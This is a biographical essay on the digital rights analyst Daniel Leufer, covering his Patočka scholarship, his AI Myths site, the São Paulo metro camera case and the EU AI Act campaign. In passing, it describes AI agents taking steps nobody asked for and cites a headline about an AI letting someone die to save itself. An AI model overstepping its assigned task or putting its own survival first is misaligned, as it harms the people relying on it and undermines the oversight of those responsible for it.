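# Daniel Leufer: from a philosophy doctorate to AI policy work at Access Now

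## Who Leufer is, and his training in philosophy (2014 to 2019)

Daniel Leufer works on artificial intelligence and human rights in Brussels as Senior Policy Analyst and Emerging Technologies Policy Lead at Access Now, a digital rights organisation. According to Access Now's staff page, *Daniel Leufer*, he focuses on AI, facial recognition and biometrics (identifying people by bodily features such as faces and fingerprints). He is also a member of an expert group on AI futures at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that compares and coordinates economic policy. The OECD's page, *Daniel Leufer*, also lists him as a member of the external advisory board of the Digital Society Institute at KU Leuven, the Belgian university where he earned his doctorate in philosophy.

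Leufer matters to EU policy mainly because he campaigned for outright bans on some uses of AI while the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, was being drafted. His employer, Access Now, was close to the centre of that campaign. It was one of ten groups that drafted a joint statement on the law for 115 civil society organisations, as the civil liberties monitor Statewatch reported in *EU: Artificial Intelligence Act must put human rights first*.

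Access Now is an international non-profit. Its technologists give round-the-clock security help to people at risk online, according to an Access Now leaflet, and the organisation leads a coalition of more than 200 groups that defends strong encryption. The Mozilla Foundation's *Cultivating Public Interest Technologists* also mentions its policy work, its grants to grassroots groups and RightsCon, its conference on human rights in the digital age. The Brussels team handles the organisation's European work, and the European AI Fund's *Interview with Fanny Hidvegi, Access Now* lists AI and data protection among the team's subjects.

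The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws of this kind. The European Parliament, whose members voters elect directly, and the Council, where ministers of the national governments sit, each decide what amendments they want. Negotiators for both then meet the Commission in closed talks, called trilogues, to agree on a single text, which becomes law only if Parliament and the Council both approve it. The AI Act took about three years to pass. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the negotiators reached a political deal in December 2023. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU AI Act*, the ambassadors of the 27 member states approved the deal on 2 February 2024 and Parliament approved it on 13 March. The Council gave its final consent in May. Outside groups have no vote, but they can offer members of Parliament draft amendments and lobby national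 ministries. Access Now states in *The EU AI Act proposal* that it supplied recommendations at every stage.

### The doctorate

Leufer came to AI policy from the history of philosophy. His page on a Belgian research portal, *Daniel Leufer*, dates his doctoral project from 1 October 2014 to 11 December 2018 and places him for most of that time at the Husserl Archives, KU Leuven's centre for phenomenology. It lists the university's own budget as the source of funding. However, an early biography on a phenomenology website, also titled *Daniel Leufer*, describes him as a doctoral researcher on GRAPH, a project on philosophy and the First World War funded by the European Research Council, the EU's fund for basic research. Leufer confirmed the connection in 2018, when he added a missing acknowledgement of the project to an article he had published the year before.

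The portal lists the philosopher Ernst Wolff beside Leufer on the thesis without giving his role, but he was probably a supervisor. Another philosopher, Nicolas de Warren, worked on the GRAPH side of a 2016 conference that the project held with the IWM, a research institute in Vienna. De Warren's research plan, in the IWM's *Nicolas de Warren*, helps explain why a project about the Great War included a thesis on a Czech thinker. He wanted to start from Jan Patočka's *Heretical Essays*, one of the last attempts to find a metaphysical meaning in that war, and then widen the study to twentieth-century philosophy as a whole.

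Patočka (1907–1977) was a phenomenologist. Phenomenology studies how things appear to us in experience, before any theory about what they are made of or what causes them. Edmund Husserl founded it, Martin Heidegger took it in a different direction, and Patočka learned from both. In *Into the World*, Ritter calls him the most influential Czech philosopher of the twentieth century. He published only a few larger works in his lifetime, as Homolka and Novotný (2017) note in their *Introduction* to a journal issue on him. The *Heretical Essays in the Philosophy of History* (1975) came out only in samizdat, typed copies that readers passed along by hand to evade censorship.

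Outside philosophy, Patočka is best known for Charter 77. Czechoslovakia's communist government had signed the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which included human rights provisions, and had ratified the United Nations covenants on human rights. In January 1977 a group of citizens published a document asking the government to honour those commitments, and Patočka became one of their spokesmen. Meacham and Tava (2020) note in *Epoché and institution* that, by its own wording, the Charter was not an organisation and "does not form the basis for any oppositional political activity". The police still treated it as opposition. Patočka died on 13 March 1977 after an interrogation. *The Origins of European Unity and Disunity in Jan Patočka's Heretical Essays*, published by Hungarian Conservative, attributes his death to injuries he suffered during the interrogation.

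Leufer called his thesis *A Ship Bound to Shipwreck. Jan Patočka's Philosophy of History*. In the abstract, he observes that Patočka's late writings on history had won growing admiration but no thorough criticism. He aims to link those writings to the rest of Patočka's philosophy, assess them critically, and find out whether they are relevant to readers now.

According to the abstract, Patočka's philosophy of history rests on two parts of his thought. One is his "asubjective phenomenology". Husserl had traced the appearing of things back to the consciousness for which they appear. Patočka disagreed, arguing that the person who perceives also appears in the world, among other things and conditioned by them, so consciousness cannot be the ground of everything else. The other part is a theory of human life as three movements: people take root among others who accept them, they work and build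 institutions to keep themselves alive, and they sometimes step back and question what they had taken for granted. Patočka held that history in the full sense begins with this questioning. A reader who finds his account of history obscure therefore has to ask whether the difficulty comes from the account itself or from these underlying theories.

### Was Patočka a political thinker?

Patočka wrote about the nature of appearing and died as the spokesman of a dissident movement, and commentators explain in different ways how the two fit together. Ritter thinks Patočka's Charter role followed logically from his idea of philosophy as a responsible way of life, but adds that Patočka had taken no active part in politics before then. Palouš (2013) instead emphasizes that from his youth onwards Patočka never confined himself to academic philosophy.

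Leufer gave his own answer in "The wound which will not close", a 2017 article in *Studies in East European Thought*. He starts from the Charter texts, where Patočka argues, like Kant, for a morality that binds everyone unconditionally. This is surprising because Patočka had usually faulted Kant for failing to grasp that human beings are historical. Leufer therefore asks whether these late Kantian texts are the only place where Patočka's philosophy can become political.

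Leufer separates a core of Patočka's philosophy, which he calls pre-political, from the political uses people can make of it. He describes this core as a conception of "ontological wounding". Ontology is the study of being, and Leufer takes Patočka to start from Heidegger's distinction between the particular things that exist and being as such. The image of a wound fits Patočka's description of people whom experience has "shaken", so that they can no longer take the meaning of their world for granted. Being shaken doesn't commit anyone to a party or programme, but it can become political in certain circumstances. In 1970s Czechoslovakia, for example, the state demanded public assent to official truths, so continuing to ask questions was enough to make someone a problem for the police. Leufer concludes that Patočka is not a political thinker as such, although his philosophy has political potential.

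The article's notes mention a list that supports the separation. Patočka once drew up a list of "heroes of our time" that included the Soviet dissidents Sakharov and Solzhenitsyn as well as Oppenheimer, Sartre and Heidegger. Sartre spent years defending communist governments and Heidegger joined the Nazi party in 1933, so whatever Patočka admired in all five did not lead them to the same politics.

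Other scholars disagree. Meacham and Tava argue that Patočka's phenomenology and his politics are continuous. They connect the two through the *epoché*, Husserl's term for suspending one's ordinary belief in the world to examine how it appears. They hold that citizens can do the same with a parliament, a nation or a founding myth, and that a good political community leaves room for this. Belejkaničová (2018), in a review in the journal *Contradictions*, goes further and finds "a clearly defined political philosophy" in much of what Patočka wrote in the 1970s.

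On the narrow question, Leufer seems to be right, largely because of what these critics concede. Meacham and Tava grant that no clear political theory emerges from Patočka's work, and that he never developed the link they describe beyond a brief reflection in an appendix. Belejkaničová likewise says that Patočka's two essays on human rights do not show how those rights connect with his asubjective phenomenology, and she praises the philosopher James Mensch for making the connection. If later readers have to supply these connections, they were not part of the core. Meacham and Tava can still reply that the core lends itself to such connections, and Leufer's phrase about political potential is compatible with that.

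Leufer also collaborated with Francesco Tava, who worked at KU Leuven's Institute of Philosophy, the address he gives in *The Brave Struggle*, his article on Patočka and Europe. Together they translated Patočka's "Intellectuals and Opposition", a 1969 text on what intellectuals can contribute to political opposition. It discusses the events of 1968 in Prague and Paris and the American student protests against the Vietnam War. The translation appeared in 2016 in *Thinking after Europe*, a volume on Patočka and politics that Tava edited with Meacham. Tava and Leufer read Patočka somewhat differently. Sergio Mas Díaz, who reviewed Tava's book *The Risk of Freedom* in the same issue of *Contradictions*, counts Tava among those who oppose an excessively Heideggerian Patočka, whereas Leufer takes a Heideggerian idea as his starting point.

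### The reification objection

Leufer's sharpest criticism of Patočka concerns the First World War and is directed at the last of the *Heretical Essays*, in which Patočka treats the whole twentieth century as a century of war. Leufer made this criticism in *The Dark Night of the Care for the Soul* (2016), his chapter in the same volume, and repeated it in a note to the 2017 article.

Patočka drew on Ernst Jünger, a German veteran and writer, for that picture. Jünger's essay *Total Mobilisation* (1930) described how the war had turned entire societies into workshops for producing force, and he expected this to continue in peacetime. Leufer calls Jünger's influence decisive, though Sternad (2017) argues in *The Force of War* that Max Scheler's wartime writings were also crucial to Patočka's essay. Patočka did not share Jünger's enthusiasm, but he kept the diagnosis that a force works through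 people and states, and that they serve it while believing they pursue peace or progress. He traced the trouble to a shift around the sixteenth century from a concern with being to a concern with having.

Leufer bases his objection on reification, a concept from the Hungarian Marxist Georg Lukács. Reification is the error of treating something people do to one another as an independent object with its own laws. For example, a price can look like a natural property of a loaf of bread when it really expresses relations between bakers, workers and buyers. Leufer thinks Patočka runs a distinct danger of reifying war. Cabinets and general staffs made the decisions that led to war in 1914. Presenting the war as the outcome of an abstract ontology obscures those decisions and makes a disaster that people could have avoided begin to look inevitable.

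A defender of Patočka could answer that he did not think humanity must stay at war for ever. He saw a way out in the "solidarity of the shaken", a bond between people on opposite sides who have lost faith in their own side's slogans at the front. This only partly answers Leufer, whose complaint is about where the wars came from. A hope of escaping them later does not explain who began them or who could have refused. The shaken also put forward no positive programme; they only refuse to be mobilised. Leufer is fairly careful in his criticism, speaking of a danger in Patočka's reading without dismissing it altogether.

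### Towards technology

After his doctorate, Leufer stayed at KU Leuven, where the research portal lists him as a member of the centre for metaphysics, philosophy of religion and philosophy of culture from November 2018 to October 2021. He also joined the university's Working Group on Philosophy of Technology. RightsCon's biography *Daniel Leufer* gives his fields as political philosophy, "especially political dissidence", the philosophy of technology, and the philosophy and sociology of war. Jünger and Patočka connect these fields, since both wrote about what industrial technology does to a society.

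The earliest items on his Access Now profile date from the spring and summer of 2019. On 8 April, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, appointed by the European Commission, published voluntary ethics guidelines for "trustworthy AI". Access Now criticized the guidelines the same day in *Laying down the law on AI* (2019), a post credited to Leufer and Fanny Hidvegi. Hidvegi was Access Now's European Policy Manager and also a member of the expert group. The post gives no job title for Leufer.

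Hidvegi and Leufer particularly approved of the experts' decision to derive their four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which would make it easier to turn them into law later. But the guidelines were not binding, and although the experts had said that AI must be lawful, ethical and robust, they left out the legal part. Hidvegi and Leufer rejected the experts' assumption that ethics could fill the gaps where law lags behind technology, arguing that human rights already cover those gaps and come with courts and standards. They wrote that open-ended ethical reflection has its place once a developer has met every legal and human rights requirement. They also complained that the Commission had filled most of the seats with business representatives. They asked it to map the existing law on AI, fix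 the gaps, and set "red lines" around uses that Europe should not permit.

One passage recalls the objection to Patočka. Hidvegi and Leufer observed that technology companies like to describe harmful uses of their algorithms as "hacks" or "bugs", although the features that make the algorithms profitable also invite the abuse. Like the essay on war, the passage draws attention to human decisions that the usual account leaves out. The similarity is weak evidence that philosophy shaped Leufer's policy work, because the idea could just as easily have come from Hidvegi, and plenty of people who have never read Lukács say the same about advertising platforms.

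The second item is Access Now's press release of 26 June 2019, *European Union: more big words on AI, but where are the actions?*, about the expert group's next document, its policy and investment recommendations. Access Now welcomed the call to ban mass-scale scoring of citizens and to limit biometrics more strictly. Its main complaint was that the experts' priority was to get AI into use across Europe as fast as possible, when safeguards and enforcement should have come first. The release is listed on Leufer's profile, but it quotes Hidvegi and does not mention Leufer. He became formally attached to Access Now that October, when it became his host for a Mozilla Fellowship.

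## The Mozilla Fellowship and the AI Myths website (2019 to 2020)

Leufer's first large project in AI policy was AI Myths, a website that answers eight common misconceptions about artificial intelligence with essays and reading lists. The idea came out of a session at RightsCon 2019 in Tunis. In Access Now's *Can we move beyond the AI hype to defend human rights?*, Leufer recalls that people from civil society, governments, companies and international institutions met there to work out how to coordinate their efforts on AI and human rights. They found that they were all spending a great deal of time refuting misconceptions, such as the belief that any regulation of AI will kill innovation, so they drew up a list of the worst ones.

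Leufer was applying at the time for an Open Web Fellowship, and the list suited his proposal. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, ran the fellowship with the Ford Foundation, an American philanthropy. Leufer won the fellowship, and Access Now hosted him from October 2019 to July 2020.

He then asked the public which myths did the most harm. In the call for survey answers, which Mozilla published, he explained that he thought the question mattered because hype also makes AI opaque. People usually blame that opacity on neural networks that nobody can interpret, or on companies that claim trade secrecy. Two of the field's founders, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, had preferred the name "complex information processing", and Leufer wondered whether the European Commission would have promised a law on a technology with that name within its first 100 days. Respondents ranked the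 myths and could propose their own, and Leufer chose the final eight after further consultation. The selection reflects what people in the policy world were tired of hearing, which may differ from what the public believed.

*The project*, a page on the AI Myths website, credits Fanny Hidvegi, Leufer's co-author on the 2019 post about the EU guidelines, with inspiring the work and guiding it throughout. The rest of the core team were Alexa Steinbrück, a software developer and artist with a degree in AI, and Zuzana Liptakova, a graphic designer. Jessica Fjeld of Harvard Law School's Cyberlaw Clinic brought in two law students, Rachel Jang and Kathryn Mueller, who worked on the project from January to May 2020. Steinbrück also reviewed drafts, as did Agata Foryciarz, Sarah Chander and Vera Tylzanowski, who read all of it more than once.

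The site went live on 29 July 2020, during that year's online RightsCon, according to AI Myths' *News*. Leufer joined the staff of Access Now after the fellowship, and in October he introduced the site to researchers with *Why We Need to Bust Some Myths about AI* (2020), an opinion piece in the open-access journal *Patterns*. The eight myths are these:

- AI has agency. Headlines credit software with things that people do with it.
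- Superintelligence is coming soon. Forecasts of machines that outstrip humanity rest on mistaken ideas of intelligence.
- The term AI has a clear meaning. It covers everything from autocomplete to facial recognition, so the harmless uses lend cover to the dangerous ones.
- Ethics guidelines will save us. Voluntary principles cannot do the work of law.
- We can't regulate AI. Companies warn that rules kill innovation, but some innovations deserve to be stopped.
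- AI can solve any problem. More data does not help where a question has no agreed answer.
- AI can be objective or unbiased. The choices of the people who build a system shape its results.
- AI = shiny humanoid robots. Most articles about AI concern software, yet the pictures show robots, often sexualized ones.

### Who acts when "AI" acts

The AI Myths essay on agency begins with a Fast Company headline, "AI can now design cities, but should we let it?" The headline referred to the work of researchers who used machine learning to analyse survey data on which streets people found beautiful or ugly, and then to edit pictures of the ugly ones. Readers who know this can ask who rated the streets, a question unlikely to occur to anyone who thinks "an AI" came up with the designs by itself. If the raters were mostly young, white and middle class, planners who relied on the tool might speed up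 gentrification.

Headlines like this also hide human labour. Leufer uses the writer Astra Taylor's word "fauxtomation" for automation that depends on unseen people. For example, human reviewers listened to samples of what people said to voice assistants, including conversations with doctors, to identify the devices' mistakes.

Readers can try out the argument with a "headline rephraser", which has a button marked "debunk". Mozilla's launch announcement, *AI Myths*, gives the example of the headline "Would AI be better at governing than politicians??", which the tool turns into a question about whether unelected people behind a smokescreen of technology would govern better than elected ones.

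Jang wrote the part on legal personality, which Leufer edited. In 2020 the European and British patent offices refused applications that named a computer system, DABUS, as the inventor of a drinks container and a flashing light. Jang worries less about patents than about who is held responsible for harm. If a system could be a legal person, its makers might shift responsibility for the harm it caused onto it. She thinks existing law may already be adequate. Under strict product liability, for instance, a supplier pays for harm from a defective product even if nobody was negligent.

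This resembles Leufer's objection to Patočka's account of the First World War, in which an impersonal force seemed to do what cabinets and generals had decided. The essay cites Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio on "sociotechnical blindness", the habit of overlooking the people and decisions that make up an AI system, but doesn't mention Lukács. Still, the parallel is stronger than in the post he wrote with Hidvegi, because the essay is mainly about how human decisions are hidden.

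The argument over agency has continued. In *AI is not an agent*, Margaryan (2025) sides with Leufer against the historian Yuval Harari, who had said that AI is an agent because it can make decisions by itself. EPIC, an American privacy organisation, complains in *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone* about similar newer headlines, including "AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself". In *Agents Without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle question the idea that agency belongs purely to individuals.

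Leufer's point about responsibility has held up better than his point about description. Developers now sell "agents", models that plan, run code and work for hours with little supervision. When an agent takes a step that nobody asked for, the description "a team used a program to do it" omits the most important fact, that no one on the team chose that step. The people who trained and released the model are still responsible for that step.

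### The case against ethics guidelines

By 2019 companies, governments and institutes had published many sets of ethical principles for AI. The AI Myths page *Ethics guidelines will save us* cites a count of 84 documents, 88 percent of them published after 2016. Leufer suspects that fear of regulation was part of the reason, though he admits that the cause is hard to establish. He quotes the researcher Rodrigo Ochigame, who argued that technology companies can accept voluntary principles or moderate rules, and that talk of "ethical AI" helps them avoid restrictive ones. Critics call this use of ethical language "ethics washing".

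The best-known accusation came from Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher in the European Commission's expert group. He had worked on the group's guidelines for nine months, and he attacked them in a newspaper when they appeared in April 2019. In the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's extracts, *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he was not proud of the compromise but thought it the best text on the subject in the world. He dismissed "trustworthy AI" as conceptual nonsense, since only people can be trustworthy, and described the ethics debate as decoration for an investment strategy. Haggstrom (2019), who had helped Metzinger draft passages that were left out of the final text, shared his disappointment and his view that industry cultivates ethical debates "to buy time".

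Metzinger also complained that the guidelines ignored long-term risks. Leufer omits this complaint from his essay, and elsewhere on the site he treats long-term risk as a distraction.

Leufer sees some use for ethics, since a development team that reflects on what it is building may well build something better. But he objects to using ethics to govern companies, because an ethicist can hardly tell an employer to abandon its product. His example is Clearview AI, a facial recognition company whose product he thinks shouldn't exist. As in the post with Hidvegi, he prefers human rights law because courts can enforce it. He now adds that human rights law starts from harms that nobody may inflict, whereas corporate principles tend to weigh one person's harm against another's gain. He then returns to red lines, citing the call for a ban on biometric mass surveillance by European Digital Rights (EDRi),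 a network to which Access Now belongs.

The contrast between rights and weighing is too sharp. Courts allow governments to interfere with many rights, including privacy, if the interference is necessary and proportionate, and judging proportion means weighing. Leufer himself weighed proportion in São Paulo in 2020, when he and a colleague wrote that the aim of advertising was not proportionate to the harm it risked. He is more open about other weaknesses, noting that the UN expert E. Tendayi Achiume has found racial equality marginal to the human rights agenda and that the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong sees cultural pluralism as a serious challenge to it.

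Later critics went further than Leufer. Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, calls AI ethics principles meaningless, isolated and toothless. Lundgren (2023), in *In defense of ethical guidelines*, finds this mostly unfair and replies that various guidelines already contain the alternatives Munn proposes. Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, thinks that criticism of AI can become a way to avoid our own responsibility for the values these systems embody. That applies to people who make the accusation of ethics-washing and stop there, but hardly to Leufer, whose agency essay traces systems back to human choices.

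The Commission published a white paper with plans for regulation in February 2020, ten months after the guidelines, and the AI Act followed. The experts may have softened their text under pressure from industry, as Metzinger believed, but in Europe, at least, industry did not get guidelines in place of law, the outcome that critics feared.

### What machine learning cannot do, and the São Paulo metro

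In *AI can solve any problem*, on the AI Myths website, Leufer uses a scheme from the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who sorts tasks by whether anyone can check the answer. Transcribing speech is a perception task with a correct answer, and more data and computing power bring a system closer to it. Other systems automate judgement. Spam filters work because people mostly agree on what spam is, but nobody could build a training set of good and bad novels that every reader would accept. Predicting social outcomes, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend, involves both disputed labels and events that have not happened yet.

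His best evidence concerns prediction. Researchers in one competition received nearly 13,000 data points on more than 4,000 families and tried to forecast six outcomes in their lives. The most advanced methods barely beat a century-old technique that used four data points, and no method predicted the outcomes well. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found something similar with COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk that an offender will commit another crime. COMPAS used 137 features, and they matched its accuracy using only age and number of previous convictions. The argument is still strong because it doesn't depend on the weakness of 2020's algorithms. If a family's records contain little information about its future, better algorithms won't improve the predictions much.

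Leufer had just worked on a court case that raised the same issue. ViaQuatro, the company that runs Line 4 of the São Paulo metro, had installed advertising screens with cameras at seven stations. Software from an American firm, AdMobilize, registered a "view" when a passer-by looked almost straight at the screen for more than half a second, then assigned that person an age group, a gender and one of seven emotions, including "neutral". Idec, a Brazilian consumer organisation, sued in 2018 and asked for at least R$100 million in collective damages. The court soon ordered ViaQuatro to switch the cameras off while the case went on.

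Access Now filed an expert opinion on 23 June 2020, according to its *Data for sale in Brazil* (2020). Verónica Arroyo, its policy associate for Latin America, signed the opinion with Leufer. ViaQuatro had argued that the system only detected faces and produced anonymous statistics. Arroyo and Leufer answer that detection establishes only whether an image contains a face, and where. To guess someone's age or mood, the software must also measure the face and sort it into a category, which European data protection authorities count as processing biometric data. An expert on ViaQuatro's side had written that the program discarded the images and measurements after its calculations. It must therefore have held them until then, and they were not anonymous even if the resulting statistics were.

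On emotion, they rely on a 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, which found that people scowl when they are not angry, are often angry without scowling, and differ in this by culture and situation. A system that detects a scowl on camera is therefore only guessing that the person is angry. AdMobilize advertised 80 percent accuracy for these guesses, but ViaQuatro had told the court that all its estimates were of low precision, to show that its data could not identify anyone.

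The objection to gender "detection" is different because better accuracy would not remove it. Arroyo and Leufer follow the researcher Os Keyes, who argues that such software treats gender as something an observer can determine from a person's body. It is especially likely to misclassify trans people, and it cannot correctly classify people who are neither men nor women. Keyes imagines a trans man who walks towards a billboard and sees it switch to an advertisement for dresses.

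On 7 May 2021 the judge, Patrícia Martins Conceição, ordered ViaQuatro not to capture passengers' images or other personal data without their prior consent. She awarded R$100,000, a thousandth of what Idec had asked for. According to Access Now's *Privacy win for 350,000 people in São Paulo*, she found that ViaQuatro had neither informed passengers nor proved that it used their images only for statistics. She also excluded a technical report from an earlier suit that three individuals had lost against the company, because Idec and the public prosecutors had had no chance to question its author (Conceição (2021), *Judgment*). Arroyo and Leufer had devoted much of their opinion to rebutting that report.

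Both sides appealed (Columbia Global Freedom of Expression, *O caso das câmeras de reconhecimento facial no Metrô de São Paulo*, 2022). On 10 May 2023 the appeal court raised the damages to R$500,000, payable to a public fund. Idec (2023) pointed out that ViaQuatro could appeal again.

Access Now won on data protection, the less ambitious part of its case. Arroyo and Leufer had endorsed Keyes's view that nobody should use automated gender recognition, but the order lets a company try it on passengers who agree. Their opinion's contribution is also hard to judge, because the court had stopped the cameras well before they filed it and Idec had support from public defenders, prosecutors and a children's rights organisation.

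### "Superintelligence is coming soon"

*Superintelligence is coming soon* is the AI Myths essay that later events have tested most severely. Leufer follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom in defining superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds across many general domains. The word "general" rules out narrow tools such as pocket calculators, which already beat everyone at arithmetic. Leufer mainly criticizes the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicted human-level AI by 2029 and a "Singularity" by 2045, in which people would merge with their machines and become a billion times more intelligent.

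Leufer begins by saying that only narrow AI exists. These systems can play chess or label images, but they are typically useless for anything else, and even a small change in the rules makes them fail. General AI, he says, is an aspiration that nobody is close to achieving. This was a common view in July 2020, but it was already becoming harder to defend. That May, OpenAI had published GPT-3, a language model that could attempt many tasks from a few written examples. AI Myths lists an article on GPT-3's limits.

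The claim is now outdated. As of late 2026, a single general-purpose model can translate a contract, write and repair software, and prove theorems that mathematicians had left open. Such models often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Leufer's related claim, that more computing power would not make AI systems more intelligent, has not held up much better. Developers achieved this breadth largely by training bigger networks on more data with more computing power, although they also changed their training methods. Researchers still disagree about whether today's models meet the essay's strict standard for general AI, the ability to do or learn any task that a human can.

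Kurzweil's measure for his 2029 prediction was the Turing test, in which a machine tries to convince a judge, through written conversation, that it is human. Leufer objects that a machine could pass because it was built to deceive judges, which is a narrow skill. He was right, as language models have since passed versions of the test without much changing the debate about general intelligence. But the objection shows only that Kurzweil chose a poor measure, and has no bearing on his date.

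For the rest of the essay, Leufer relies on "The implausibility of intelligence explosion," published in 2017 by François Chollet, a machine learning researcher then at Google. Chollet argued that intelligence is always specialized for a body and a setting. A human brain in an octopus's body would probably fail, and a superhuman brain in a human body would achieve little more than a clever person does. Chollet also reasoned that if raw brainpower were enough, people with exceptional IQs would already be solving the world's major problems, which they are not.

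Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about superintelligent AI, replied to Chollet in December 2017. He accepted that no mind can be good at every conceivable problem. But he argued that the problems that matter are those in the real world, and that human brains are far more general than octopus brains at solving them, which is why humans have walked on the Moon. He also thought that the differences between people are too small to tell us much about a mind well beyond the human range.

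The record since then favours Yudkowsky on generality. Language models have no body and never grew up anywhere, yet they do a good deal of intellectual work. Chollet can answer that they learned it from what embodied people wrote and that they act through tools people made, so much of their ability still comes from culture. How far a model can go beyond what people have given it is an open question.

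Chollet's position has also changed. In a 2019 paper, "On the Measure of Intelligence", he proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, and he devised a set of visual puzzles to do this. OpenAI's model o3 did well on them in December 2024. Chollet called this a surprising and important advance but said that o3 was not general AI. The next month he announced Ndea, a company that aims to build general AI. His 2017 essay argued against the idea of an intelligence explosion and did not rule out general AI, so this is not quite a reversal.

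Leufer addresses the intelligence explosion last. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so each generation would build a cleverer one. Chollet replied that people have been improving their tools for centuries without a runaway result, because every gain meets new obstacles: "Exponential progress, meet exponential friction." He added that human brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Leufer concludes that improvement will be gradual, and says that a lack of computing power is not why inequality and climate change persist.

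Part of Good's loop now exists. Leading AI companies use their models to write most of their code and do a growing share of their research, which they probably wouldn't do if thinking had never held them back. Physical limits also slow progress, since experiments need chips, and chips need factories and electricity. The main dispute about an intelligence explosion today is whether extra research labour can overcome those limits, and the essay doesn't settle it. The remark about inequality is true but irrelevant, since a machine could surpass every living scientist and still be unable to end poverty.

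Leufer ends by conceding that nobody can definitively refute speculation about superintelligence, because an unprecedented technological leap might surprise the sceptics. He then takes back most of this concession by joking that the same is true of the idea that an alien superintelligence is already on its way to destroy us. The joke looks worse now than it did in 2020. His practical complaint was that talk of future machines makes the damage AI does today seem minor. That complaint never depended on his technical premises, so someone who expects superintelligence within a few years could still agree with it.

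## The campaign over the EU AI Act (2020 to March 2024)

When Leufer joined Access Now's staff in August 2020, the European Commission was planning a law on AI but had not yet proposed one. He spent the next three and a half years trying to shape it. He was Europe Policy Analyst by March 2021 and Senior Policy Analyst by December 2023. He probably gained the additional title of Emerging Technologies Policy Lead after May 2024, since his author biography in a law review article from that month doesn't mention it.

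Hidvegi told the European AI Fund that Access Now was lucky to have the AI Act "in Daniel Leufer's hands". She added that her Brussels team was tiny compared with the number of people working on such laws at companies, governments and EU institutions, so it depended on coalitions. Her remark shows that Leufer led Access Now's work on the Act, but not which articles of the law he changed, and most of the campaign's demands had many signatories.

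The campaign for red lines had begun before Leufer joined the staff. In May 2020 EDRi called on governments to ban the capture and processing of biometric data in publicly accessible places. In June Access Now answered the Commission's white paper with six recommendations, including a ban on uses of AI that no safeguard could make acceptable. In October Access Now and EDRi responded to critics who wanted high-risk AI to be "the exception rather than the rule". They said that the point of identifying risks is to protect people's rights, and that keeping the high-risk list short is not a goal in itself.

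### Rights or risks

Leufer's main argument about the design of the law dates from 17 February 2021, two months before the Commission published its proposal. In *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks*, Hidvegi, Leufer and Massé (2021) objected to the whole risk-based approach. Estelle Massé led Access Now's work on data protection.

A risk-based law sorts uses of AI by how much harm they are likely to do and sets duties to match. The white paper had proposed that a system should normally count as high-risk only if it was used in a risky sector, such as health, and its particular use there was likely to cause significant harm. A hospital's appointment-booking program would meet only the first condition.

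Companies already assess risks to their own operations, and the three authors think risk assessment is useful for that purpose. Under the planned law, however, companies would weigh their own interests against other people's rights and would gain by reporting a low risk. Calling a danger a risk also implies that some safeguard can always reduce it to an acceptable level. For example, a firm selling facial recognition for public squares could promise better accuracy and shorter data storage, then argue that little risk remains. Leufer and his co-authors say that such a system is incompatible with human rights however well it works.

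Their model was the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It requires risk assessments in some situations, but it is based on rights that apply at every level of risk. People can ask a corner shop for the data it holds on them, just as they can ask a bank.

Access Now wanted anyone who develops or deploys an AI system to prove, through a human rights impact assessment, that it does not violate rights. This duty would apply to public bodies and companies in every field, with independent experts and regulators involved before launch and at intervals afterwards. Risk could then help decide what follows from the assessment. Access Now used automated gender recognition to show why the duty should be universal. The technology looks trivial, so a risk-based law could easily classify it as low-risk despite the harms Leufer had described in the São Paulo case. Access Now also wanted bans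 on uses that no safeguard can fix, and had already joined 61 other organisations in asking the Commission for red lines.

The Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 addressed part of this by combining levels of risk with outright bans. The Next Web (2023) describes the same structure in the final deal, which places no duties on spam filters, places many on recruitment software, and bans uses with unacceptable risk. The opposition in the article's title was too simple, since a risk-based law can contain red lines. Leufer's side still had a valid criticism about everything below the top levels. As Access Now complained in 2023, the approach confines human rights protection to a limited number of listed uses.

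Defenders of the risk-based approach appeal to proportionality, the principle that a law should impose no more than its aim requires. Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, a study supported by the technology industry association CCIA Europe, writes that the Act's stated reasons for being risk-based are proportionality and avoiding over-regulation. Proportionality is a serious objection to Access Now's alternative, under which even a spam filter would need a human rights impact assessment. No one has much practice in writing these assessments, either. Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025), in *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act*, point out that existing methods cover one right or a related group of rights, and they fear that the burden of the new assessments will fall hardest on public bodies and small firms.

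Calling rights "non-negotiable" overstates the case in the same way as the contrast Leufer draws on AI Myths between rights and weighing. But the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also requires any limit on a right to respect its essence, so no benefit can justify a use of AI that destroys that essence. This helps Leufer and his co-authors, but they would have to show, for each use, that it destroys the essence of a right.

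The Act's legal basis better supports their worry about trading rights away. The Act rests partly on the EU's power to protect personal data and partly on its power to harmonise the internal market. Lewis and colleagues conclude that measures to protect rights other than privacy will apparently have to be balanced against the free movement of AI systems. In May 2024, Leufer and Hidvegi returned to the argument in *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking* and warned that other countries were likely to copy the approach.

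### The coalition

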